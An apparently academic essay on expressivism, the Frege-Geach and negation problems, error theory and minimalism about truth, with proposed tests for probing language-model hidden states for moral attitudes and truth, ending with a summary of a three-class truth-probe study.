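The argument with the conditional is valid, but the argument about disapproving is not. If a bully threatened to hurt a child unless everyone who disapproves of lying also disapproved of getting little brothers to lie, it might be wrong to have one attitude without the other. But the threat would not make it wrong to get your brother to lie. Blackburn's theory can't distinguish the two arguments, because it assigns the same attitude to both premises listed above.

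A person can be irrational without contradicting themselves. "It is raining but I don't believe that it is" would be absurd to say, but it could easily be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a moral counterpart, "Laughing is wrong, but I don't believe that it is". If a clash of attitudes were enough for logical inconsistency, this sentence would be a contradiction, but it doesn't appear to be one.

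Blackburn later replaced disapproval with commitment. On the revised theory, someone who accepts "Murder is wrong or stealing is wrong" is committed to disapproving of at least one of them, and must disapprove of murder if they have ruled out disapproving of stealing. The theory can treat a conditional the same way by rewriting it as an "or" sentence. Woods thinks this avoids van Roojen's objection, because "or" no longer expresses the same attitude as "wrong". Schroeder disagrees, arguing that some simple predicate could also express the new attitude, and the same problem would then arise for that predicate.

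Schroeder long thought this problem was fatal for all theories of this kind, but later saw a possible solution. The supposedly bad result is harmless for one predicate, "false". "It is false that lying is wrong and getting your little brother to lie is not" has the same logical consequences as the conditional, at least if "if" has the meaning it has in elementary logic. The conditional could therefore express the same attitude that "false" expresses, which Schroeder calls disagreement. A full solution would still have to prove that states of disagreement stand in the right rational relations to one another.

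### Ruling out worlds and norms

Gibbard started instead from the possibilities that a judgment rules out. "Sam lied" rules out every possible world, or way the world could be, in which Sam did not lie. In Gibbard's theory, a moral judgment can also rule out systems of norms, which are sets of rules that forbid, permit or require actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1990 version represents a judgment by the pairs it rules out, each made up of a possible world and a system of norms. In 2003 he replaced norms with plans but kept much the same structure.

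Only the norms matter for the argument about lying, and there are four possibilities.

| Lying | Getting your little brother to lie | "Lying is wrong" | "If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Forbidden | Allows this system | Allows this system |
| Forbidden | Permitted | Allows this system | Rules it out |
| Permitted | Forbidden | Rules it out | Allows this system |
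| Permitted | Permitted | Rules it out | Allows this system |

Accepting both premises rules out every system except the one that forbids both acts, so the conclusion follows. "Lying is wrong" makes the same contribution to both premises because it divides the systems in the same way each time.

Because each pair includes a world, the theory also handles factual premises. "Sam lied" leaves only pairs in which Sam lied, and "Lying is wrong" leaves only pairs in which the norms forbid lying. In every remaining pair, the norms forbid what Sam did. Ayer allowed this kind of argument, from a shared principle and a fact to a verdict, and Gibbard's theory makes explicit the consistency that emotivism assumed.

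It also seems to distinguish van Roojen's two arguments. A system of norms could forbid lying but permit getting your little brother to lie. The same system could also forbid disapproving of lying without disapproving of getting him to lie. The conditional rules out that system, but the claim about disapproving does not.

The state of mind that these sets of pairs are supposed to describe remains unclear. Gibbard says that plans can disagree with one another much as beliefs can. According to Woods, Schroeder objects that this assumes what needs explaining, and Schroeder and Nicholas Unwin raise the same objection using the word "not". Gibbard's framework also deals most easily with people whose plans cover every situation. Real people are often undecided about whether to blame someone, and a theory of moral judgment has to distinguish this from thinking that blaming and not blaming are equally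 fine.

Hybrid theories avoid much of the trouble by giving "wrong" descriptive content as well as an attitude. For example, "Lying is wrong" might express the belief that lying violates people's rights, together with disapproval of whatever violates rights. The content of the belief accounts for the sentence's logical relations, and the speaker expresses the same general disapproval even when the sentence appears inside a conditional. Woods grants that this solves the problem, but worries that it relies so heavily on belief that little of noncognitivism's original appeal may be left.

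Philosophers still disagree about how serious the problem is for noncognitivism. Schroeder thinks it makes noncognitivism look very unpromising as an account of moral language, while Woods sees several workable approaches, each with its own drawbacks. Either way, the objection is strongest against Ayer's simple version, which doesn't explain what "wrong" contributes to a sentence's meaning when nobody is condemning anything.

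### What a probe might register after "if"

These philosophers were writing about human language, not hidden states, but their arguments may help distinguish several things a direction might track. Suppose "Lying is wrong" scores highly along some direction. If the direction tracks disapproval expressed in the text, the score should drop when the same words come after "if", where nobody is condemning lying. If it tracks whether a sentence is true, or whether the model accepts it, the conditional as a whole should get its own score. If it tracks only familiar combinations of words, adding "if" might hardly change the score.

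| Sentence | Disapproval expressed | Acceptability of the whole sentence | Familiarity of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying is wrong. | High | High | High |
| If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong. | Low | High | High |
| If telling the truth is wrong, then getting your little brother to tell the truth is wrong. | Low | High | Low |
| If lying is wrong, then telling the truth is wrong. | Low | Low | Mixed |

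The conditional about telling the truth is especially useful, because most people would reject both of its parts but could accept the whole.

A model such as Llama computes each hidden state from the current token and the ones before it, so the hidden state over "wrong" is the same in "Lying is wrong if promises matter" as in "Lying is wrong". Researchers should therefore put "if" at the start of the sentence. To score the whole conditional, they should use the hidden state at its end, since Marks and Tegmark found that information about a whole statement gathers there.

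A drop in the score after "if" would not by itself show that the direction registers disapproval. Someone who says "If Paris is in France, then Paris is in Europe" does not assert that Paris is in France, so a direction that registers what a text asserts would also give factual sentences a lower score after "if". A much larger drop for moral sentences than for factual sentences of the same form would be some evidence that the direction registers disapproval.

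The lack of a drop would not rule out disapproval either. People don't stop disapproving of lying when they say "if lying is wrong", and a model might have a lasting attitude that any mention of lying activates. We would expect this on hybrid theories, because the disapproval remains in the background. On Blackburn's theory, the conditional also expresses disapproval, but of a combination of attitudes. The test works best against the simple idea that "wrong" only adds a tone of horror.

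### A moral modus ponens test

Modus ponens is the argument form that goes from "if P, then Q" and "P" to "Q". A more demanding test would put the premises of a moral argument of this form in a prompt and measure how they change the score of the conclusion. Lying is a poor subject for this test, because a model may well give "Getting your little brother to lie is wrong" a high score without any premises. Woods uses an argument with a conclusion that most people reject: murder is wrong, and if murder is wrong, then stealing is permissible, so stealing is permissible. But if the model already gives "Murder is wrong" a high score, the conditional might change the conclusion's score without the other premise.

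Acts on which there is no settled verdict would make a cleaner test. The premises could be "Whistling at dusk is wrong" and "If whistling at dusk is wrong, then humming at dusk is wrong", and the conclusion would be "Humming at dusk is wrong". Researchers would score the conclusion after both premises, after each one alone and after neither, and calculate

I = s(both) − s(conditional only) − s(whistling only) + s(neither)

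where s is the score of the conclusion. Suppose that the score is 1 with neither premise, 1.5 with the conditional only and 2 with the whistling premise only. If each premise simply nudges the score upwards, perhaps because it contains the word "wrong", the score with both will be 2.5 and I will be 0. If the premises work together as an argument, the score with both might be 5, which makes I equal to 2.5.

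The test would also need controls. Factual arguments of the same form would show how large an effect to expect. Irrelevant premises would show how much of the effect comes from merely adding text, which can shift the scores of factual claims too.

Another control could replace "wrong" with a made-up word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by the philosopher James Dreier, in which people greet Bob by saying "Bob is hiyo". The word fits grammatically into "If Bob is hiyo, then there is a dingo about", but knowing that people use it as a greeting is not enough to understand the whole sentence. If replacing "wrong" with "hiyo" left the effect on the conclusion unchanged, the result would show that the model can follow the form of an argument, but not that "wrong" has any content for the model.

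Schouten and colleagues' experiment on New York's shortest day closely resembled this test but used factual claims. It showed that factual premises can affect a conclusion's score, but left open whether moral premises would too.

Van Roojen's objection suggests that researchers could also replace the conditional with "It is wrong to disapprove of whistling at dusk without disapproving of humming at dusk". If this raised the conclusion's score as much as the conditional did, the direction might be responding to clashes between attitudes, or to shared words, rather than to logic. If only the conditional raised the score, Blackburn's 1984 theory would poorly describe what the direction responds to. Gibbard's theory would fit that result as well as cognitivism does, because he designed it to make moral sentences obey the same logic as factual ones.

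## Three ways to negate a moral judgment

Someone who has never thought about whether whistling at dusk is wrong differs from someone who has decided that it isn't, but neither disapproves of it. Expressivists who say that calling an act wrong expresses disapproval have to explain what the second person has that the first lacks. Unwin (1999), in *Quasi-Realism, Negation, and the Frege-Geach Problem*, showed that this is hard even for sentences whose only logical word is "not".

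Unwin was criticising Blackburn's analysis, on which thinking that something ought to be the case is "hooraying" it. Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, restates the problem using "wrong" and disapproval. A "not" can go in three places in "Jon thinks that murder is wrong", but in only two in "Jon disapproves of murder".

| Place of "not" | Jon's view | The same view as disapproval |
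|---|---|---|
| None | Jon thinks that murder is wrong. | Jon disapproves of murder. |
| With "thinks" | Jon does not think that murder is wrong. | Jon does not disapprove of murder. |
| With "wrong" | Jon thinks that murder is not wrong. | ? |
| With "murder" | Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong. | Jon disapproves of not murdering. |

If Jon has never considered whether murder is wrong, he does not think that murder is wrong. If he thinks that murder is not wrong, he has considered the question and regards murder as permissible. If he thinks that not murdering is wrong, he regards murder as obligatory. A theory of moral language must distinguish all three cases.

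Perhaps "not wrong" expresses disapproval of something else. Expressivists explain contradictions between sentences by clashes between the attitudes they express, and the clashes we understand best involve one attitude towards two incompatible things. Believing that grass is green clashes with believing that it isn't, and intending to leave clashes with intending to stay. Schroeder calls attitudes like belief and intention inconsistency-transmitting. Wondering is not one of them, since we can wonder whether grass is green and also whether it isn't without inconsistency.

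Suppose disapproval works like belief. "Whistling is not wrong" would then contradict "Whistling is wrong" by expressing disapproval of something, x, that is incompatible with whistling. "Not whistling is not wrong" would express disapproval of something, y, that is incompatible with not whistling. Since x rules out whistling and y requires it, x and y are also incompatible, so the two "not wrong" sentences should contradict each other. They don't, because most people think both whistling and not whistling are fine. So "not wrong" can't express disapproval of anything.

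### Adding tolerance

Expressivists can fill the gap in the table by adding a second attitude, tolerance. If "Murder is not wrong" expresses tolerance of murder, each of Jon's possible views gets its own description. But "Murder is wrong" and "Murder is not wrong" contradict each other, and it is unclear why disapproving of murder and tolerating it should be inconsistent in the same way. They are different attitudes towards the same thing, and nothing in the theory connects them.

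Schroeder compares this with someone who believes in two separate, unanalysable properties, permissibility and impermissibility, and who uses "not permissible" to mean "impermissible". This person can't explain why nothing can be both, only insist that nothing can. The contradiction between "permissible" and "not permissible" would also have nothing to do with the meaning of "not".

The number of unexplained attitudes grows without end. Thinking that drinking is wrong and that driving is wrong is different from disapproving of the two combined, so it needs a new attitude. Its negation needs another, and so on. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accept this and define each attitude by the inferences it supports. Schroeder replies that they have listed what expressivists need to explain without explaining it.

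The same objection applies to Gibbard's later theory. It represents a judgment by the imaginary, fully decided planners who could agree with it, and simply assigns the negation to all the others. Because these planners always favour either doing an act or not doing it, the theory also can't distinguish "Whistling is not wrong" from "Not whistling is wrong". Dreier proposed letting planners be indifferent, which distinguishes the two sentences but still assumes that disapproval and tolerance clash without explaining why.

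### Being for blaming

Schroeder's own solution starts from the fact that "Grass is not green" causes no such trouble. This is because believing something to be green has two parts, the general attitude of belief and the property of being green, and "not" can go between them. If "Grass is green" instead expressed a single unanalysable attitude towards grass, believing-green, we could say that Jon doesn't believe-green grass, but we would have nowhere to put the "not" in "Jon thinks that grass is not green".

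Disapproval could have two parts as well. Schroeder suggests that it combines a general positive attitude, "being for", with a relation such as blaming. Someone who is for doing something will tend to do it, other things being equal. On this view, to think that murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for murder.

| Jon's view | Schroeder's analysis |
|---|---|
| Jon thinks that murder is wrong. | Jon is for blaming for murder. |
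| Jon does not think that murder is wrong. | Jon is not for blaming for murder. |
| Jon thinks that murder is not wrong. | Jon is for not blaming for murder. |
| Jon thinks that not murdering is wrong. | Jon is for blaming for not murdering. |

On this account, tolerating murder is being for not blaming for murder, while disapproving of murder is being for blaming for it. The two attitudes clash because nobody can both blame and not blame for murder, just as intending to leave clashes with intending to stay. This explanation assumes only that being for is inconsistency-transmitting, meaning that being for two inconsistent things is itself inconsistent.

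The same method handles Geach's argument about lying. Let α stand for blaming for lying and β for blaming for getting your little brother to lie. "Lying is wrong" expresses being for α. The conditional premise, read as "either lying is not wrong or getting your little brother to lie is wrong", expresses being for (not α, or β). Someone who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion is for α, for (not α, or β), and for not β. These three things are logically inconsistent, so they can't all be carried out together, whereas Blackburn, with his 1984 theory, could only call such a person's attitudes fractured.

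The choice of blame has drawn two objections. Sinclair (2011), in *Moral Expressivism and Sentential Negation*, points out that some utilitarians think an act can be wrong without being blameworthy, and a theory of what "wrong" means shouldn't rule out their view by definition. Schwartz and Hom (2014), in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*, object that the theory ties moral judgments to the wrong motives. If Sally's thinking that charity is required consists in being for praising people who give, it motivates her to praise them, but not to give. This is a serious problem because the link between moral judgment and motivation is a main attraction of expressivism.

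Schroeder offers blame only as an illustration and mentions "avoiding" as an alternative. Using avoidance instead seems to weaken both objections. A utilitarian can avoid an act without blaming anyone for it, and a person with a motive to avoid murder hardly needs a separate motive not to murder. Schwartz and Hom argue that seeking to give to charity still differs from giving, but that gap is much smaller than the one between praising and giving.

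### The cost for ordinary descriptions

The larger problems come from descriptive sentences. "Murder is wrong and grass is green" contradicts both "Murder is not wrong" and "Grass is not green". If every contradiction comes from holding one attitude towards incompatible things, all three sentences must express the same attitude. Expressivists can't say this attitude is belief, because that would make moral judgments beliefs, so they have to treat belief as a kind of being for.

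The extra place for "not" that moral sentences needed is one too many for descriptive sentences, as Mabrito explains in *Being For*, a review of the book in which Schroeder develops the theory. Schroeder first treats believing that grass is green as being for proceeding as if grass is green, which means taking it as settled when deciding what to do. The rule for "not" then makes "Grass is not green" express being for *not proceeding* as if grass is green. But believing that grass is not green should be being for proceeding as if it is *not green*. The two are different, because a sensible person who hasn't yet looked at a tossed coin doesn't proceed as if it landed heads, but doesn't proceed as if it landed tails either.

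Schroeder's repair gives each sentence a pair of attitudes, a stronger and a weaker one. Writing P(g) for proceeding as if grass is green, "Grass is green" expresses being for each member of the pair

⟨P(g), not P(not g)⟩

To negate the sentence, we put "not" in front of both members and swap them. Two of the negations cancel, which leaves

⟨P(not g), not P(g)⟩

The stronger member is now the belief that grass is not green, as it should be. But for moral sentences, the two members must be identical, or the original problem returns.

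This causes trouble with "might". According to Incurvati and Schlöder's *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, Schroeder suggests that "might" removes the stronger attitude and keeps the weaker. That works for "Grass might be green", which then expresses being for not proceeding as if grass is not green. But if the two attitudes are identical for moral sentences, "Murder might be wrong" expresses the same attitude as "Murder is wrong". Schroeder accepts that some part of the theory must change.

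*Synopsis of being for* (2009) explains that tense and the word "most" cause further difficulties, which are part of why Schroeder is pessimistic about expressivism. *Against Being For* (2022) argues that the theory of belief also fails.

Even so, if the theory is right that factual beliefs and moral judgments are both states of being for, we might expect one truth direction to cover both. A direction that worked equally well on "Paris is in France" and "Stealing is wrong" would therefore count mainly against theories on which the two kinds of judgment are different kinds of mental state, not against every form of noncognitivism.

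### Other explanations of the clash

Baker and Woods, in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*, argue that clashes between two different attitudes are common and no harder to explain than clashes between beliefs. Mabrito sketches an explanation in which attitudes are inconsistent when their aims can't all be achieved. For example, disapproving of stealing might aim to bring about blame for it, while tolerating stealing would aim not to bring about that blame. The sketch is plausible, but it works by giving disapproval an internal part that "not" can apply to, as Schroeder did.

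Sinclair describes the missing attitude more fully by treating moral attitudes as policies for responding to things. Thinking murder wrong might be a policy of avoiding it and urging others to do the same. Someone who thinks murder is not wrong rejects that policy and is therefore committed to responding in some other way, without necessarily having chosen which. The two attitudes conflict because nobody can respond in both ways.

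Sinclair distinguishes two kinds of people with no view. An Indifferent person hasn't considered the question or hasn't found enough reason to answer it. An Agnostic thinks there can't be enough reason either way. Neither is committed to any response to murder, so neither has rejected the policy of avoiding it. This distinguishes them from someone who thinks murder is permissible, as long as having no policy doesn't count as "some other way" of responding.

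In Sinclair's alternative proposal, negation changes what speakers do with an attitude. Someone who says "Murder is wrong" advertises an intention to defend disapproval of murder in discussion, whereas "Murder is not wrong" advertises an intention to attack it. This explains arguments between people well, but it works less well for "If whistling is not wrong, humming is not wrong". A speaker can say this without intending to attack anything, so Geach's challenge returns.

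Incurvati and Schlöder start with assent and dissent, the attitudes people express by answering "Yes" or "No" to a question. They treat the clash between the two as basic and explain "not" by rules. Under one such rule, anyone who assents to "Grass is not green" is committed to dissenting from "Grass is green". The rules for most descriptive words lead from assent to assent. For example, assenting to "John is a bachelor" commits a speaker to assenting to "John is unmarried". The rules for "wrong" connect assent to disapproval. Assenting to "Murder is wrong" commits a speaker to disapproving of murder, and vice versa.

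This provides the missing place for "not", because the speaker assents to a whole sentence and "not" can go anywhere inside it. "Murder is not wrong" therefore requires no special attitude of tolerance. Incurvati and Schlöder admit that they don't explain why assent and dissent clash. Their reply, that Schroeder doesn't explain why belief and being for transmit inconsistency either, seems fair.

Their theory also distinguishes between dissenting from a claim and assenting to its negation. Suppose Alice says that Kim or Lee will win an election, and Bob answers, "No, Kim, Lee or Park will." Bob dissents from Alice's claim but doesn't assent to its negation, since he thinks Kim might win. If Park then drops out, Bob can accept what Alice said without changing his mind. Someone who says "Murder is not wrong" dissents more firmly, and would have to change their mind to accept that murder is wrong.

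The theory allows a language model to have one direction for assent, covering both factual and moral claims, and a separate direction for disapproval. Its rules concern what speakers are committed to, so a speaker could assent to "Murder is wrong" without disapproving of murder. A high score for that sentence on the assent direction would not show that the model disapproved of murder.

### Does the trouble lie in "required" and "permitted"?

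Schwartz and Hom think that Unwin's problem has little to do with expressivism. They find a similar pattern in "Sally loves playing tennis". With the stress on "love", "Sally doesn't *love* playing tennis" can mean that she merely likes it or that she dislikes it. They explain that loving tennis means liking everything about it. "Everything" is a quantifier, a word for how many or how much, and negating it leaves open whether Sally likes some things about tennis or nothing.

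They find a hidden quantifier in moral words too. An act is required of George if we approve of his doing it whatever he happens to want, and permitted if we approve of his doing it given some of the desires he might have. If d stands for a set of desires, the word "all" provides an extra place for "not":

| Sally's view | Analysis |
|---|---|
| Sally thinks that giving to charity is required. | Sally approves of: for all d, giving. |
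| Sally does not think that giving is required. | Sally does not approve of: for all d, giving. |
| Sally thinks that giving is not required. | Sally approves of: not for all d, giving. |
| Sally thinks that not giving is required. | Sally approves of: for all d, not giving. |

Approval applies directly to the act, so the analysis keeps the link with motivation. However, it has trouble with heroism. Regardless of what a soldier wants, we may approve of her throwing herself on a grenade without thinking that she is required to do it. Schwartz and Hom acknowledge this case and suggest that heroic acts may be required in some wider sense, but many people would reject that suggestion.

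Schwartz and Hom argue that "good" avoids the problem, at least when it is used to recommend a choice. If "Magic is better than Bird" means that we should draft the basketball player Magic Johnson before Larry Bird, the only possible recommendations are to draft Johnson first or to draft Bird first. Someone who says that neither player is better gives no recommendation, and Schwartz and Hom conclude that such a person has no view about which is better.

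This is the weakest part of their case. A scout who has studied both players and judges them equal has a view, and could defend it against someone who prefers Bird. Schwartz and Hom themselves warn that being undecided about whether wearing heels is permitted is different from having decided that it is. Being undecided about which player is better seems different from judging them equal in the same way. Even if they are right about "good", tests that use "wrong", "required" or "permitted" still need Unwin's distinctions.

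### Scoring "wrong" and "not wrong" separately

The distinctions these philosophers drew suggest a test for language models, though none of them proposed one. Researchers could score "X is wrong" and "X is not wrong" separately along the same direction. Some experiments already include sentences such as "This is not wrong". Adding "Not doing X is wrong" would separate acts that are merely permitted from acts that are required.

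Suppose a probe scores claims from 0 (rejection) to 1 (acceptance), and gives about 0.5 to claims the model can't settle, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even". The scores below are invented to show the patterns to look for.

| View of X | "X is wrong" | "X is not wrong" | "Not doing X is wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condemning it | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Permitting it, but not requiring it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
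| Requiring it | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Having no view | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Being inconsistent | 0.9 | 0.9 | Varies |

Sinclair's Agnostic might reject both of the first two sentences, producing two low scores. Two high scores could come from either a model with contradictory moral views or a probe that ignores the "not". If the same probe gives high scores to both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", it is ignoring the "not".

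The unsupervised method of Burns, Ye and colleagues penalises the last two patterns in the table, so fitting a probe to moral sentences this way could hide those patterns.

A direction that tracked approval would produce different results. Let v(X) be a model's approval of X, with negative numbers for disapproval. If approving of an act means disapproving equally of not doing it, then

v(not X) = −v(X)

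A model that rates whistling and not whistling as equally fine favours neither, so v(whistling) = v(not whistling). Since v(not whistling) = −v(whistling) as well, both values must be 0. But a model with no view about whistling also favours neither, so its approval is 0 too.

| View of whistling | Approval of whistling | Approval of not whistling | Acceptance of "Whistling is not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
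| Wrong | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Required | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.9 |
| Permitted, but not required | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| No view | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

A probe that reads only approval must give the last two rows the same score, however it converts approval into a score. Moving permission up to 0.2 would not help, because approval of not whistling would then be −0.2, as if the model mildly disapproved of it. Separate scales for approval and disapproval would not help either, since both could be zero in both rows.

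To run the test, researchers need an act that the model classifies as permissible and one that it doesn't classify either way, in sentences that are otherwise alike. They could end two prompts with "What Dana did on Tuesday was not wrong". One prompt would begin by stating that Dana whistled on Tuesday, and the other would state only that Dana did something. A direction that tracks acceptance should give the final sentence a higher score after the whistling, while a direction that tracks approval should give about the same score in both cases. The difference may be small, because most things people do aren't wrong and a model could reasonably assign a high probability to the sentence without knowing the act. Ending the prompts with "What Dana did on Tuesday was not silent" would show how much the same information changes the score of a factual claim.

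A clear difference between the two prompts would count against a single scale of approval, but not against expressivism in general, because Schroeder, Sinclair, and Incurvati and Schlöder all designed their theories to distinguish judging an act permissible from having no view about it.

Scores near 0.5 are hard to interpret, because a probe that doesn't work on moral sentences would also produce them. Adding "might" avoids this problem. If a model represents Dana's act as neither wrong nor permissible, "What Dana did might be wrong" and "What Dana did might not be wrong" should both score high, rather than near 0.5. If it represents the act as permissible, "What Dana did might be wrong" should score low.

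## Whether moral sentences are true, false or neither

Exactly one of the sentences "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" is true. Philosophers disagree about whether the same holds for "Stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is not wrong", so it is unclear what even a perfect truth probe should output for them.

Moral realists think such pairs do work this way. If stealing is wrong, the first sentence is true and the second is false, whatever anyone thinks about it. Realists may not know the answer in a particular case, and they can allow that a few cases are too vague to have one.

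Relativists hold that a moral sentence is true or false only relative to a standard, such as a society's moral code, much as "It is noon" is true or false only relative to a time zone. "Gambling is wrong" is true under a code that forbids gambling and false under one that allows it. Critics object that someone who condemns gambling seems to disagree with someone who defends it, whereas someone in London who says it is noon doesn't disagree with someone in Tokyo who says it isn't.

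Error theorists think that moral sentences are meant to state facts, but that those facts don't exist. *A New Argument for Moral Error Theory* describes two main versions of the theory. In both, moral judgments commit us to something that doesn't exist. In the first, it is reasons for action that bind people whatever they want, and in the second, it is normative relations that nobody could explain in other terms.

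Classical emotivists think moral sentences are neither true nor false. Ayer argued that a sentence states something only if experience could bear on it or it is true by definition, and he thought moral sentences meet neither condition.

| Theory | "Stealing is wrong" | "Stealing is not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Realism, if stealing is wrong | True | False |
| Relativism | True by codes that forbid stealing | True by codes that allow it |
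| Error theory | False, in the usual version | Disputed |
| Classical emotivism | Neither | Neither |

### A puzzle for error theorists

The disputed entry in the table comes from an argument that error theory contradicts itself:

1. Error theorists hold that all moral claims are false.
2. "Lying is wrong" is a moral claim, so it is false.
3. If a sentence is false, its negation is true. So "Lying is not wrong" is true.
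4. Whatever is not wrong is permissible. So "Lying is permissible" is true.
5. But "Lying is permissible" is a moral claim too, so it is false.

Harrop reaches a contradiction without mentioning permissibility. Suppose that "Murder is not wrong" is a moral claim. Error theorists must then call it false, along with "Murder is wrong". But if it is false that murder is not wrong, then murder is wrong, so "Murder is wrong" is true.

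The philosopher Charles Pigden, who named this the Doppelganger problem, proposed limiting the theory to claims that ascribe a moral property. "Lying is wrong" ascribes one, but "Lying is not wrong" only denies that lying has it, so an error theorist can call the denial true. This blocks Harrop's argument but not the five steps, because "Lying is permissible" seems to ascribe a property too.

Error theorists therefore also need to reject step 4. On an island with no laws, fishing is not illegal, but no law permits it either. Similarly, if there are no moral standards, lying is not wrong, but nothing makes it permissible. Jonas Olson, who defends error theory, explains that step 4 sounds right because people who call an act "not wrong" are normally judging it by some moral standard, so their listeners take them to mean that the standard allows it. An error theorist who calls an act "not wrong"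 has to add that they don't mean this.

This reply seems reasonable for everyday language, but it is hard to combine with the standard theory of what words like "ought" and "may" mean. In that theory, the context supplies a ranking of possible worlds. An act is wrong if it happens in none of the top-ranked worlds, and permissible if it happens in at least one. *Formulating moral error theory* credits the philosopher Christine Tiefensee with showing that no ranking fits error theory. Take two worlds that differ only in whether Sam lies. If they rank equally, both lying and honesty are permissible for Sam. If one ranks higher, what Sam does in the lower-ranked world is wrong. Error theorists want to deny both results.

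They could say that there is no moral ranking for the context to supply, but then "Lying is wrong" is no longer obviously false. It might instead resemble "The king of France is bald", which many philosophers think is neither true nor false because it takes for granted that France has a king. "The king of France is not bald" has the same problem, because it takes the same thing for granted. If "Lying is wrong" and "Lying is not wrong" both take moral properties for granted, neither has a truth value, and the puzzle disappears at step 2. Dines notes in *Ethics Without Errors* that some formulations of error theory say that moral propositions lack a truth value.

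If a model represented both "Stealing is wrong" and "Stealing is not wrong" as neither true nor false, the result would fit emotivism and this version of error theory equally well, even though error theorists think moral judgments are beliefs and emotivists think they are not.

It may also be difficult to limit error theory to morality. IAI's *What If There's Nothing You Should Do?* contends that the best arguments for error theory apply to all normative judgments, including those about what is permissible and what we have reason to believe. A defender of this wider theory has to reject step 4, because the theory also applies to claims about what is permissible.

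### Truth without much in it

Most expressivists today don't accept Ayer's claim that moral sentences are neither true nor false. They rely on minimalism about truth, a view whose best-known defender is the British philosopher Paul Horwich. According to minimalists, everything there is to know about truth follows from examples such as this one:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

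Calling a sentence true just repeats it. The word "true" is still useful because it lets us endorse sentences without repeating them, as in "Everything Anna said is true". But truth is not a deep relation between words and the world that a theory of truth should explain.

If that is right, anyone willing to say that stealing is wrong can also say that "Stealing is wrong" is true. An expressivist who disapproves of stealing can say both without giving up expressivism, since both sentences express the same disapproval. Ayer himself thought that "is true" adds nothing to a sentence. He could still deny that moral sentences are true because he thought they make no statement that could be true.

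That option suggests an objection to the expressivists' shortcut. Frank Jackson, Graham Oppy and Michael Smith argued in 1994 that a minimal account of the word "true" doesn't settle which sentences are truth-apt. Commands aren't truth-apt, and "It is true that shut the door" makes no sense. "It is true that stealing is wrong" does make sense, but the three philosophers thought a sentence needs more than good grammar to be truth-apt. If it must also express a belief, expressivists first have to show that moral judgments are beliefs in the relevant sense, which they have traditionally denied.

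Blackburn's quasi-realism starts from attitudes and tries to justify talking as realists do. In *Spreading the Word*, he proposed that a moral judgment is true if the attitude it expresses belongs to the best possible set of attitudes, the set we would reach by improving the ones we have. Later he relied more on minimalism about truth, under which someone who accepts a moral judgment needs almost no further justification to call it true.

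Other realist-sounding sentences are harder for Blackburn to explain. He reads "Stealing would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" as another moral judgment, not as a claim about facts that don't depend on us. The speaker disapproves of stealing even in an imagined world where everyone approves of it. Blackburn takes "I might be mistaken about gambling" to express the worry that a better-informed or more sensitive version of the speaker would feel differently. The philosopher Andy Egan objected in 2007 that, on this account, I can think your convictions are mistaken even if nothing you would count as an improvement could shake them, but I can't think this about my own.

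### Creeping minimalism

If quasi-realism succeeds, it may become hard to tell apart from realism, a worry that Dreier called "creeping minimalism" in 2004. Minimalism about truth spreads easily to other words. If it is true that stealing is wrong, it seems to be a fact that stealing is wrong. If that is a fact, stealing seems to have the property of being wrong. And anyone who sincerely says so seems to believe it. An expressivist who accepts minimal accounts of "fact", "property" and "belief" can agree to all of this, so it becomes hard to find a sentence that a realist would accept and an expressivist would reject.

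Dreier, building on suggestions by several other philosophers, answers by asking each side to explain what makes a state of mind a particular moral judgment. Suppose Anna judges that stealing is wrong. A realist will mention wrongness in the explanation because, on the realist's view, Anna's thought is about that property. An expressivist will mention Anna's tendency to avoid stealing, to blame thieves and to plan accordingly, but not wrongness. The two sides don't disagree in this way about the belief that Paris is in France, since both would mention Paris and France.

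This also gives the right result for error theorists, who would say Anna's thought is about wrongness even though nothing has that property. It works less well for realists who think moral truths need no support from outside morality and decline to give this kind of explanation. But it restores a difference between Blackburn and most realists.

Realists and quasi-realists both expect moral sentences to behave like sentences that can be true or false. "Stealing is wrong" can be negated, and it can follow "if" or "it is true that". If a probe gives "It is true that stealing is wrong" the same score as "Stealing is wrong", that result doesn't favour either view.

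Dreier's question is harder to answer for a language model than for Anna. Models learn to call stealing wrong only from people's verdicts, but that doesn't force an expressivist answer, because they also learn about Paris only from text. Any difference between the two cases would be in what explains the text. Paris helps explain why people write that it is in France. Realists and expressivists disagree partly about whether the wrongness of stealing helps explain why people write that stealing is wrong, and examining a model's hidden states can't settle that.

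### A probe with three answers

Emotivism and the king-of-France version of error theory both imply that moral sentences are neither true nor false. An ordinary truth probe has only two classes, true and false, so it can at most give such a sentence a middling score, which is hard to interpret.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a third class, "neither", to true and false. They count a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, as false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and as neither otherwise.

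The researchers wrote roughly 22,650 statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of nouns, some affirmative and some negated. For the third class they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". A program generated these names from letter patterns in real names, and the researchers removed any they found in databases, dictionaries or web searches.

The probe combines three classifiers, which pick out true statements, false statements and the rest. It examines the hidden states across the whole sentence instead of only the last one, because the word that determines whether a statement is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", may come well before the end of a longer text. A calibration step also lets the probe abstain when it can't assign a single label.

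The researchers tested 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They scored the probe with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The table gives averages across the models, with no abstentions.

| Probe fitted on | Tested on cities | Tested on medicines | Tested on nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
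| Nouns | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

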